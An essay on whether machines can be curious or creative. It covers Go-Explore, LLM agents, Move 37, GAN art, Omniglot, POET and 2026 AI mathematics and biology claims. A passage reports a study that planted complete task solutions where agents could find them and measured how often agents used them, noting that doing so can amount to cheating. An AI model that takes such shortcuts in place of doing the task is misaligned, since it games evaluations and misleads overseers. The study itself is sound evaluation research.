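The 2021 work extended the method to a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. Go-Explore's trained networks succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent given an intrinsic reward for reaching rarely visited states never succeeded, even with 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration stage. But in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which also used intrinsic rewards, passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, although under easier conditions.

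### How much of this was curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, proposed criteria that help to determine whether a machine is curious. They argued that a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and it keeps what it has learned. A fully open-ended agent would also decide for itself what to investigate. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and the criteria come largely from the line of research he started, so other researchers might define curiosity differently.

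By these standards, the agents that tried to predict the next screen come fairly close to the basic form of curiosity. They learned how the game responded, chose actions that led to surprise and stored what they learned in their weights. But they pursued prediction error even where they could learn nothing from it. Random network distillation is a weaker case, because it measures whether a screen is unfamiliar rather than predicting what an action will do.

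Go-Explore, which did best on Montezuma's Revenge, hardly counts as curious. In 2019 its exploration stage pressed buttons at random and made no predictions. It succeeded by recording the places it had reached and returning to promising ones, which is closer to a systematic search than to curiosity. A high score on a game with sparse rewards is therefore poor evidence of curiosity.

Stahl saw infants match their actions to what had surprised them, which none of these programs did. An agent rewarded for surprise learns to return to surprising places. It isn't rewarded for working out why its prediction failed or for choosing a test that would distinguish between explanations. The difference may be smaller than it looks if infants also begin by trying many actions and keep the informative ones. But infants apply what they have learned to new toys, while the Mario agents had trouble when the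 colours changed.

### Agents built on language models

By 2026 researchers were asking the question about agents built on language models, which can run programs, search the web and carry out experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues argued that most of these agents explore by chance. The agents' weights normally stay fixed while they work, and sampling several answers adds variety without improving the model's predictions.

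They illustrated the difference with an agent studying a new material. One kind of agent would generate varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment that best distinguished the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next experiment. On Stahl's account, the infants tested the toy car in a similar way.

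A fair objection is that a language model does learn during a task, because earlier results stay in the text it is working from and improve its later predictions. According to the paper, this may count as updating predictions, but agents still choose their actions mainly to finish the task, and the improvement disappears when the text no longer fits in the model's working context. Saving notes can preserve the improvement, but it doesn't change how the agent chooses its actions. Voyager, the paper's example, builds up a library of useful programs but does not choose its actions to improve its predictions.

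A few systems come closer to curiosity. WorldLLM, from 2025, keeps written hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them after each round of observations, and looks for events that the hypotheses predict badly. AutoDiscovery compares how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after it is tested on real data, then uses the size of the change to decide where to look next. Both still depend on people to supply the environment or the data. Whether a program can also invent the problems is a separate question, which researchers have studied as open-endedness.

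Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents follow up on unexpected discoveries. They put each task's complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, three models found the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, one model saw a command described as returning the complete solution. It saw the command in 97.5% of attempts and used it in 0.5%.

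The models may have ignored the solutions for reasons other than a lack of curiosity. Using a ready-made answer can look like cheating, so a model trained to follow instructions might leave it alone. But how often models used the solutions also changed with conditions that have little to do with honesty. Giving one model more time to reason raised its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. In another test, adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to use solutions they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing. The instructions that most encouraged agents to investigate files also gave the best results on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, so investigating seems useful in normal work. The models tested were not the strongest available by late 2026, and the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

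*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a related failure, "premature exploitation", in which agents act on a plan before they know enough about their surroundings. The researchers measured how many important places, objects and possible actions an agent discovered, and trained agents to explore first. Their results suggest that this helps agents adapt to unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, also tests this kind of exploration, and leading models improved greatly on it during 2026.

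Gopnik has continued to distinguish sharply between children and AI. In 2023 she and two colleagues argued that language models are good at imitating and passing on what people already know, but poor at making the kinds of discoveries children make by exploring. In 2025 she and three co-authors described large models in the journal Science as a cultural and social technology, comparable to print or markets, that gives people access to what others have learned. That description fits models trained on human writing better than agents that run their own experiments. Her 2019 description of AI systems as passive no longer applies to those agents, which gather some of their own data, though usually to answer a question a person has asked.

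## Could a machine make something new?

The curious agents of 2018 and 2019 searched for things that already existed in games and mazes people had built, whereas creativity means producing something new. By 2019, the best-known candidates for machine creativity were a surprising move in Go, a portrait that sold for a large sum at auction, and computer-composed music.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

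The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied many of the terms for this debate. An essay on the philosophy site IAI gives the usual definition of a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Boden's 1998 paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* described three ways to arrive at one.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as many jokes and poetic images do. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, which is everything the rules of a style or field allow. A composer who writes a new fugue explores such a space. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Arnold Schoenberg did this in the early twentieth century when he wrote music with no home key.

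Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how one describes the space's rules. Go's official rules let a player place a stone on almost any empty point, but strong players also have conventions about which points are sensible. A good move that breaks a convention is exploratory if the space includes all legal play, but arguably transformational if it includes only what people understood as good play.

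In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) argued that AI could model all three kinds of creativity, in some cases with impressive results. She thought that whether a computer could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer. In her 1998 paper, she had predicted that AI would find it easier to generate new ideas than to evaluate them. The best-known cases of the following decades fit that prediction well.

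### Move 37

In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players normally avoided this so early in a game because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said that AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The program played it anyway because its search found that the move led to good positions, and it went on to win the game.

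People had chosen the game, the goal of winning and the human games from which AlphaGo first learned. The program chose the move and evaluated it by estimating its chances of winning from the positions that would follow. A single win does not prove that the move was the best available, but the program's influence on human players is easier to see. In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly wrote that experts had learned from AlphaGo and its successors that openings they had long dismissed could win. He quoted the top player Shi Yue, who said AlphaGo's games were how he imagined games "from far in the future".

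Lee also played a surprising move in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo's network had assigned it about the same low probability. Rarity alone therefore does not distinguish the machine's creativity from the human's.

### A portrait and some music

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat, for $432,500. The Paris art collective Obvious had made it with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator D looks at a picture and gives the probability that it is a real painting x from the training collection. Both networks work on the same quantity:

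average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The discriminator is trained to make this quantity as large as possible, and the generator is trained to make it small. If the discriminator gives real paintings a probability of 0.9 and the generator's pictures 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two and gives both 0.5, the quantity falls to about −1.39. Obvious printed this formula in the corner of the portrait as a signature.

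The training rewards resemblance to existing portraits and does not reward originality. Much of what looked new about the picture, such as its smeared, unfinished face, may have come from the network imitating those portraits imperfectly. Obvious chose the old portraits for training, selected the picture to print, and provided the title and frame. It adapted code that another artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

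Other artists divided the work in a similar way. For *The Butcher's Son* (2018), Mario Klingemann used two GANs to produce thousands of images, judged them on pose and detail, and chose one to refine.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil programmed a computer to compose recognisable music in 1965, when he was 17. By 2019, according to Kelly, networks trained on Bach's chorales could write pieces that fooled even experts. The singer Taryn Southern released an album whose percussion, melodies and chords came from a program. She wrote the lyrics and kept adjusting the program until it produced what she wanted.

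| Case | What the machine chose | What people chose | How the result was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | The move | The game, the goal and the first training games | AlphaGo's search, then the result of the game |
| *Edmond de Belamy* | The pixels | The training portraits, the final picture, the title and the frame | The discriminator for resemblance, people for everything else |
| Imitations of Bach | The notes | Bach's chorales as the model | Listeners comparing them with Bach |
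| Southern's album | Percussion, melodies and chords | The lyrics and the adjustments to the program | Southern's own taste |

All four are exploratory, or combinational at most, unless Move 37 counts as changing the conventions of good play. They also support Boden's prediction about evaluation. AlphaGo could evaluate its own move because Go has a winner, but in art and music people had to decide which results were worth keeping.

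### The Omniglot challenge

Omniglot, the handwriting test that the AI Index used as evidence about concept learning, offered a controlled way to study a modest kind of creativity, whereas art sales and famous games are hard to compare. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed what researchers had done with the test in the three years since its release.

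They had asked for a single model that could match people at five tasks: recognising a new character after seeing it once, breaking it into pen strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing characters to fit an unfamiliar alphabet, and inventing them with no alphabet as a guide.

Their own model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, their order and how they join. Given an image, BPL looks for programs that are probable by this rule:

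p(program given image) ∝ p(image given program) × p(program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the image is a plus sign. One program draws two long strokes that cross, and another draws four short strokes that meet in the middle. Both would produce the image equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the last term. If people use the two-stroke program with a probability of 0.02 and the four-stroke one with 0.0001 (made-up figures), the two-stroke program is 200 times as probable.

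BPL uses recordings of people drawing characters in other alphabets to learn which strokes and joins are common. It recognises a character by inferring a program from one image and checking how well that program explains another. It draws a new example by running the program again with small variations, and invents a character by assembling a new program from strokes it has learned.

The task in the recognition test is to match one image of a new character to one of 20 others, all from the same alphabet. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

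| | After training on 30 alphabets | After training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

Elsewhere in the review, Lake and colleagues give 4.5% for BPL. This is the same as the human figure and may be a mistake, but BPL did about as well as people by either figure.

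Many of the newer networks had seemed closer to human performance because researchers had made the task easier. A prototypical network, which trains on thousands of small one-example problems, got 13.7% wrong on the original test. It got 4.0% wrong when the characters came from different alphabets and its makers had added rotated copies of the training characters. One network beat the human figure within a single alphabet, with an error of 1.5%, but it needed both rotated copies and distorted images. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so training on dozens gives a network an advantage people do not have.

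For the drawing tasks, judges tried to tell the machine's work from a person's. A score of 50% means they could only guess.

| Task | Judges' accuracy with BPL |
|---|---|
| Breaking a character into strokes | 59% |
| Drawing new examples | 52% |
| Inventing characters for an alphabet | 49% |
| Inventing characters freely | 51% |

Neural networks had made less progress here. Some produced convincing new examples of a character. Others varied it too much or too little, and their strokes tended to run together. When networks tried to extend an alphabet, the results were often blurry. Lake and colleagues thought free invention was within reach of existing networks, but noted that nobody had checked whether they were just copying characters from training. No new model had attempted all five tasks.

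BPL succeeded partly because its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that such assumptions were controversial but argued that they were "so far necessary" for learning from so little. The built-in knowledge also limited what BPL could create. It could combine strokes into a letter nobody had drawn, but it could not have produced a script made of knots in string, which it had no way to represent. In Boden's terms, its creativity was combinational and exploratory.

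Researchers largely solved the easy version of the Omniglot test before the hard one. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) observed that most published work still used the easy version, in which the characters come from different alphabets. It also reported that Omniglot's creators believed networks had not reached human level on the original task without heavily expanded training data. Two months later, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) introduced a harder replacement in *OmniPrint* because recent methods had become almost perfect at Omniglot classification.

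### Deutsch: a fixed goal is the opposite of thought

The physicist David Deutsch believed that game programs improved by moving further from creative thinking. His essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), in the collection *Possible Minds*, begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Most guesses are wrong, so a thinker needs a supply of new ones. Deutsch argued that updating probabilities, as Bayesian methods do, can only adjust existing guesses or choose among them.

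Deutsch then applied this to chess. Every chess program has had the task of finding a line of play that leads to checkmate or at least a draw. He claimed that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design had come from narrowing the program's search to promising lines. A general intelligence could choose to lose, play the most interesting continuation or invent a different game. A chess program cannot consider these options because its makers have excluded them, and it plays well because of that exclusion.

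Deutsch added that when people try to understand something, their objectives are also ideas, which they invent and revise as they go. He concluded that researchers would have to abandon the method of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, states more bluntly that, as a computer program, "AI is the opposite of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

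Deutsch was right about how chess programs improved. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, and its goal of winning was fixed. But a narrower search can still produce new ideas. AlphaGo found Move 37, which human convention ruled out, while also pursuing a fixed goal.

BPL is a partial counterexample to Deutsch's claim about Bayesian methods, since it builds characters that nobody has drawn. He could answer that its designers fixed the kinds of strokes and joins, so all its characters were already possible. But every sentence one can write with 26 letters was also already possible, and some of those sentences express new ideas.

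Evolution raises a more serious difficulty for his conclusion. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this unchanging standard produced people who choose their own goals. Deutsch himself said that thought was only known to have begun once, in the evolution of human ancestors. He objected to simulating that process because it would cause suffering, not because it could not work. If selection by a fixed standard can produce a creative thinker, then training on a fixed objective might too, even if the resulting thinker cannot itself have a fixed objective. GPT-2 offers weaker support for the same point. It was trained only to predict text, yet it could attempt translation and summaries, although a person still had to ask for them.

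Deutsch does not object to the idea of a creative computer. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Walker, he called himself a computer program and agreed with the psychologist Steven Pinker that human thought has some mechanism, but he objected to treating thought as a procedure for solving one specified problem. More recently, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. On this view, a machine's answer to a hard question matters less than whether it chose the question and had a reason to care about it. Researchers in 2019 were already working on programs that invent their own problems, such as POET, which creates obstacle courses for simulated walkers.

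### Kelly: creativity needs a community

Kelly argued that an idea is creative only if some community comes to accept it as good, even if that takes years. A toddler at a piano may play a sequence of notes that nobody has played before, but this is not creative in any meaningful sense. The greatest creators also change what the community counts as good, as Schoenberg did for music.

Kelly granted that a program could rewrite its own rules of composition and produce music as strange as Schoenberg's once was. But he argued that listeners accepted Schoenberg because they heard in his music a vision of what the modern world needed, and that they could not hear such a vision in a piece they knew was only the output of an algorithm. Machines could therefore meet existing standards but not change them. Go was no counterexample, because a Go strategy is good only if it wins, and no program can change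 that standard.

Kelly also argued that a machine could not massively surpass people in mathematical creativity. Suppose a machine produces a supposed proof of something important. If mathematicians can understand it, the machine has not massively surpassed them. If even the best of them cannot, Kelly would not count it as a proof, since proving something means proving it to someone.

Kelly allowed that people might one day attribute creativity to machines, but said this would be because "we will have denigrated ourselves". If a community's acceptance makes an idea creative, it is unclear why acceptance should stop counting when the creator is a machine. Kelly's answer depends on what people ought to value, so no future success by a machine could refute the claim about art. In *There's no such thing as AI art*, the philosopher Matravers later defended a related position without relying on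 a community, arguing that a painting without an intention behind it is not art because an artist, unlike an AI, stakes something on each decision. This may be a good reason to value human art more, but it does not show that a machine's output cannot be new.

The mathematical argument leaves out some possibilities. A machine might find a proof that experts could follow but none of them could have found, or produce more good proofs in a month than a whole field does in a year. It might also check a proof that no person understands. Kelly considered this last case and thought that accepting such proofs would reduce mathematics to "a single bit of information: yes or no". He also conceded that a machine with a clever, understandable proof might deserve to be called a creative mathematician, but he compared it to a virtuoso rather than to Emmy Noether or Alexander Grothendieck, who introduced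 new forms of reasoning.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Kelly's comparison suggests sorting the later evidence into new solutions, which answer questions someone has already asked, and new concepts, which give people different questions to ask or new ways to reason. A new concept succeeds only if others take it up.

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 specialists in language processing. Expert reviewers, who did not know where each idea came from, rated the model's ideas as more novel (about 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8 for the specialists') but slightly less feasible. Only about 5% of the ideas the model generated were distinct from one another.

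The following year the same researchers had 43 specialists carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours on the work. Reviewers then judged the finished projects, again without knowing the source. Scores fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, and the human ideas ended up with higher scores on several. The samples were small and the model is now old. But the result is a reason to be careful about judging creativity from proposals, because an idea can look original and have weaknesses that show up only in practice. The experiments showed that the model could make new combinations, but they did not show that it had produced a valuable new concept.

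### Solving open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has produced much stronger evidence, because a proof settles whether an idea works. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test based on 68 of them that Bloom considered especially significant and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, within a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

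In the first official run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

One of the five, number 1 in Bloom's catalogue, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that it never falls below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. A disproof of this kind may require an ingenious construction, but it answers a question that Erdős posed.

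Progress was fast after that. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

OpenAI announced this release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 of its manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and the mathematician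 Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can repeat the work with the model.

### How much of it is right?

OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts it released. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traced the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reported that OpenAI had revised fourteen more. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group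 had said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings.

Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that he wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which its model had failed. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on. Epoch AI's smaller test is more informative here because it also counts the failures.

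On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It said its models had proved, for any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a thin needle in every direction. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), OpenAI had Lean versions of both results within a day of generating them, but they still needed independent review. The third result concerned the mathematical foundations of the Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

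A Lean check can also leave people unsure what a machine has proved. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a valid solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different solutions. Credit was also disputed, because the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

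These cases partly support Kelly's worry about proofs that people cannot understand, because people may struggle to use even sound mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on how often points in a plane can be the same distance apart, ran to 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand one of the October manuscripts, which was on one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more positive, calling the release the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

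### Were there new concepts as well?

Most of these results are new solutions to questions people had already posed, in some cases decades earlier. They go far beyond anything computers had done in mathematics by 2019, when Kelly could fairly describe computers' contributions as checking huge numbers of cases. But they do not contradict his distinction between a virtuoso and a mathematician who changes the field.

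Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was doing part of what Deutsch said programs could not do. But generating many narrow questions is much easier than knowing which ones are worth asking.

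OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, says that the disproof about distances had already inspired further developments. If other mathematicians adopted a method from the proof, that would be good evidence of a new concept, but this claim is the company's own, made only a few months after the disproof.

Many mathematicians expect to keep this part of the work for now. Willison (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum profile in which Terence Tao imagines people doing the creative parts of large projects while AI does most of the technical work. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* quotes a commentator who wanted universities to put more emphasis on formulating problems and less on completing proofs.

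### The disputed enzyme discovery

Results in biology are rarely as decisive as a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual one. People chose the type of enzyme and the data, while the agents selected which examples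 were interesting. That is a larger share of the judgement than Southern or Obvious had left to their programs.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

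Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and the dispute involves both. If Mestre's account is right, the finding was not new in history. It could still have been new to Claude if the agents reached it independently, and that would be real evidence of their ability. It would be much weaker evidence if information from his conversations had reached the model.

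The discovery is not yet a new concept in either case. Anthropic has not found out what the system does or published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, and it became important only after people worked out what it was for.

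## Could a machine keep inventing its own problems?

In most of the recent results in mathematics and biology, people chose the question, or at least the data to search. Natural evolution produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence over billions of years without anyone setting it questions. Researchers call this open-endedness, the ability of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal.

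Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, contrasted evolution with machine learning, where a program finds one or perhaps a few solutions and is then finished. They used trees and giraffes to show how evolution keeps going. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and their leaves created an opportunity for a tall animal that could not have existed before.

Self-play gave even the strongest game programs of 2019 better and better opponents, but the game stayed the same. Clune wrote in *AI-GAs* (2019) that no amount of self-play at Go or Dota would produce an agent that could drive, write poetry or do science. Stanley argued in *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) that open-endedness should rank with AI among the great challenges in computing, though nobody had yet worked out how to write it as an algorithm.

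### Searching without a goal

Most training methods keep changes that bring a program closer to its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that this can stop the program from reaching the goal. Suppose a robot in a maze earns more reward as its straight-line distance to the exit shrinks. It may settle in a dead end beside the exit, because the route out first leads away from it.

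Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and favours robots that behave differently from earlier ones. In a maze, behaviour can simply mean where the robot ends up, and its novelty is the average distance d to the k nearest places where other robots have ended up:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

If a robot stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from the three nearest places where earlier robots stopped, its novelty is the average of those distances, 2. A robot that stops 8, 9 and 10 metres away scores 9, so the search makes more altered copies of it. Dead ends soon stop being novel, which pushes the search into the rest of the maze.

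Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search did significantly better than goal-directed search at both maze navigation and two-legged walking. In the walking task, it started with robots that could not walk and found better gaits, on average, than breeding the best walkers did.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious a goal is, the less guidance it gives. Clune cites the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. All of them would fail, so the scores would not show which bacteria to keep. He also points out that the microwave oven came from radar research, and that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to it.

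Woolley and Stanley tested the argument in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing the ones they like. They took pictures that users had discovered without planning to and set them as targets for the same algorithm that had produced them. The algorithm failed to reproduce them.

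These results are evidence against goals that give poor guidance along the way. They don't show that all fixed goals mislead. Winning at Go is a fixed goal, but in self-play even a beginner wins about half its games and can learn from the difference between wins and losses.

Novelty search also has limits. People have to decide which differences count, since a robot can fall over in countless uninteresting ways. Stanley and colleagues acknowledged that such methods stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has a limited number of places to go. They concluded that the most powerful open-ended system would have to generate new problems as well as new solutions.

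### POET's obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a program that did both. POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It begins with flat ground and an untrained network. At each moment the walker earns:

reward = 130 × distance forward − 5 × change in tilt − 0.00035 × motor effort

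A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a total of at least 230. POET then repeats these steps:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly changes their settings, for instance by widening the gaps.
2. It tries existing walkers on the new courses and rejects a course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike those it has already made.
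3. It trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifting the weights toward the versions that did better.
4. Every so often it tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the walker already there, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The list holds up to 20 pairs in the main experiments, and the oldest drop out to make room.

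The fourth step, transfer, could help in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with low stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the croucher. More training on flat ground alone had not taught the croucher to stand, and after the same amount of further training, the croucher scored 309 and the upright walker 349.

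### Could direct training do as well?

Wang and colleagues picked five hard courses that POET had invented and solved, then trained new walkers directly on each one. Each walker trained for up to 16,000 steps with the same method POET used.

| Course | Best score in five direct attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
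| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's walkers scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained ones typically got caught in the trap Lehman and Stanley had described. They learned to walk up to the first dangerous obstacle and stop, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the researchers chose courses it had already solved. It might have failed on a hard course that someone else designed, and Wang and colleagues said that POET was not guaranteed to reach a particular target.

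A second test gave the rival method more help by training walkers on a series of courses that grew steadily harder until they matched one of POET's. This often worked for the easiest of the three difficulty classes but fell well short on the other two. The hardest class had gaps at least twice as wide as those on a standard test course, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. Each attempt could use as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to its solution, not counting POET's work on other courses. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

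The clearest evidence for transfer came from switching it off. In three runs without it, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

### The edge of POET's world

POET could vary only the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. People had chosen these settings and given each a maximum, so the program would eventually run out of harder courses. The walker's body and the rule for scoring it never changed. Clune pointed out that POET could not have invented a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. In Boden's terms, POET explored a space of courses but could not transform that space.

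*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original POET still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. The new version used a small neural network to draw landscapes, which greatly increased the range of possible shapes, but it still produced only terrain for a walker to cross.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune, who helped create POET, saw it as a first step toward an algorithm that would produce general intelligence by itself. He thought most researchers were following a "manual" approach, in which they invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. His alternative had three parts, which he called pillars:

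- Searching automatically for the design of the neural network. Programs had already found designs that beat the best human ones on ImageNet.
- Learning the learning method itself, so that an agent gets better at picking up new tasks. A method called ANML had learned to handle 600 tasks in sequence without the usual catastrophic forgetting.
- Generating the problems and surroundings an agent learns from. POET belonged here, and Clune considered this the hardest pillar and the one researchers understood least.

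He gave two main reasons to expect this to work. In computer vision, learned features had replaced hand-designed ones, and he expected the same to happen to the machinery of learning. Evolution, a simple algorithm, had also already produced human intelligence. The second reason shows that such a process is possible, but we can't infer much from one case about how likely it is to succeed or how much computing it needs.

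The obvious objection was the amount of computation required. Clune accepted that evolution had used an unfathomable amount, but he hoped researchers could identify what had made it work and reproduce it without most of that computation. He also conceded that the manual approach had an advantage while computing remained scarce.

A deeper difficulty was deciding what to reward the problem generator for. A generator can easily produce endless puzzles that are new, difficult and pointless. Clune suggested favouring problems that an agent learns faster because of what it learned on earlier ones, as long as they still teach it something. This would filter out arbitrary puzzles, but he left open how to keep the generator to problems that people find interesting or useful. Stanley and colleagues had already suspected that innovation depends partly on the observer's point of view. For example, bicycle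 gears are a clever invention only if there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

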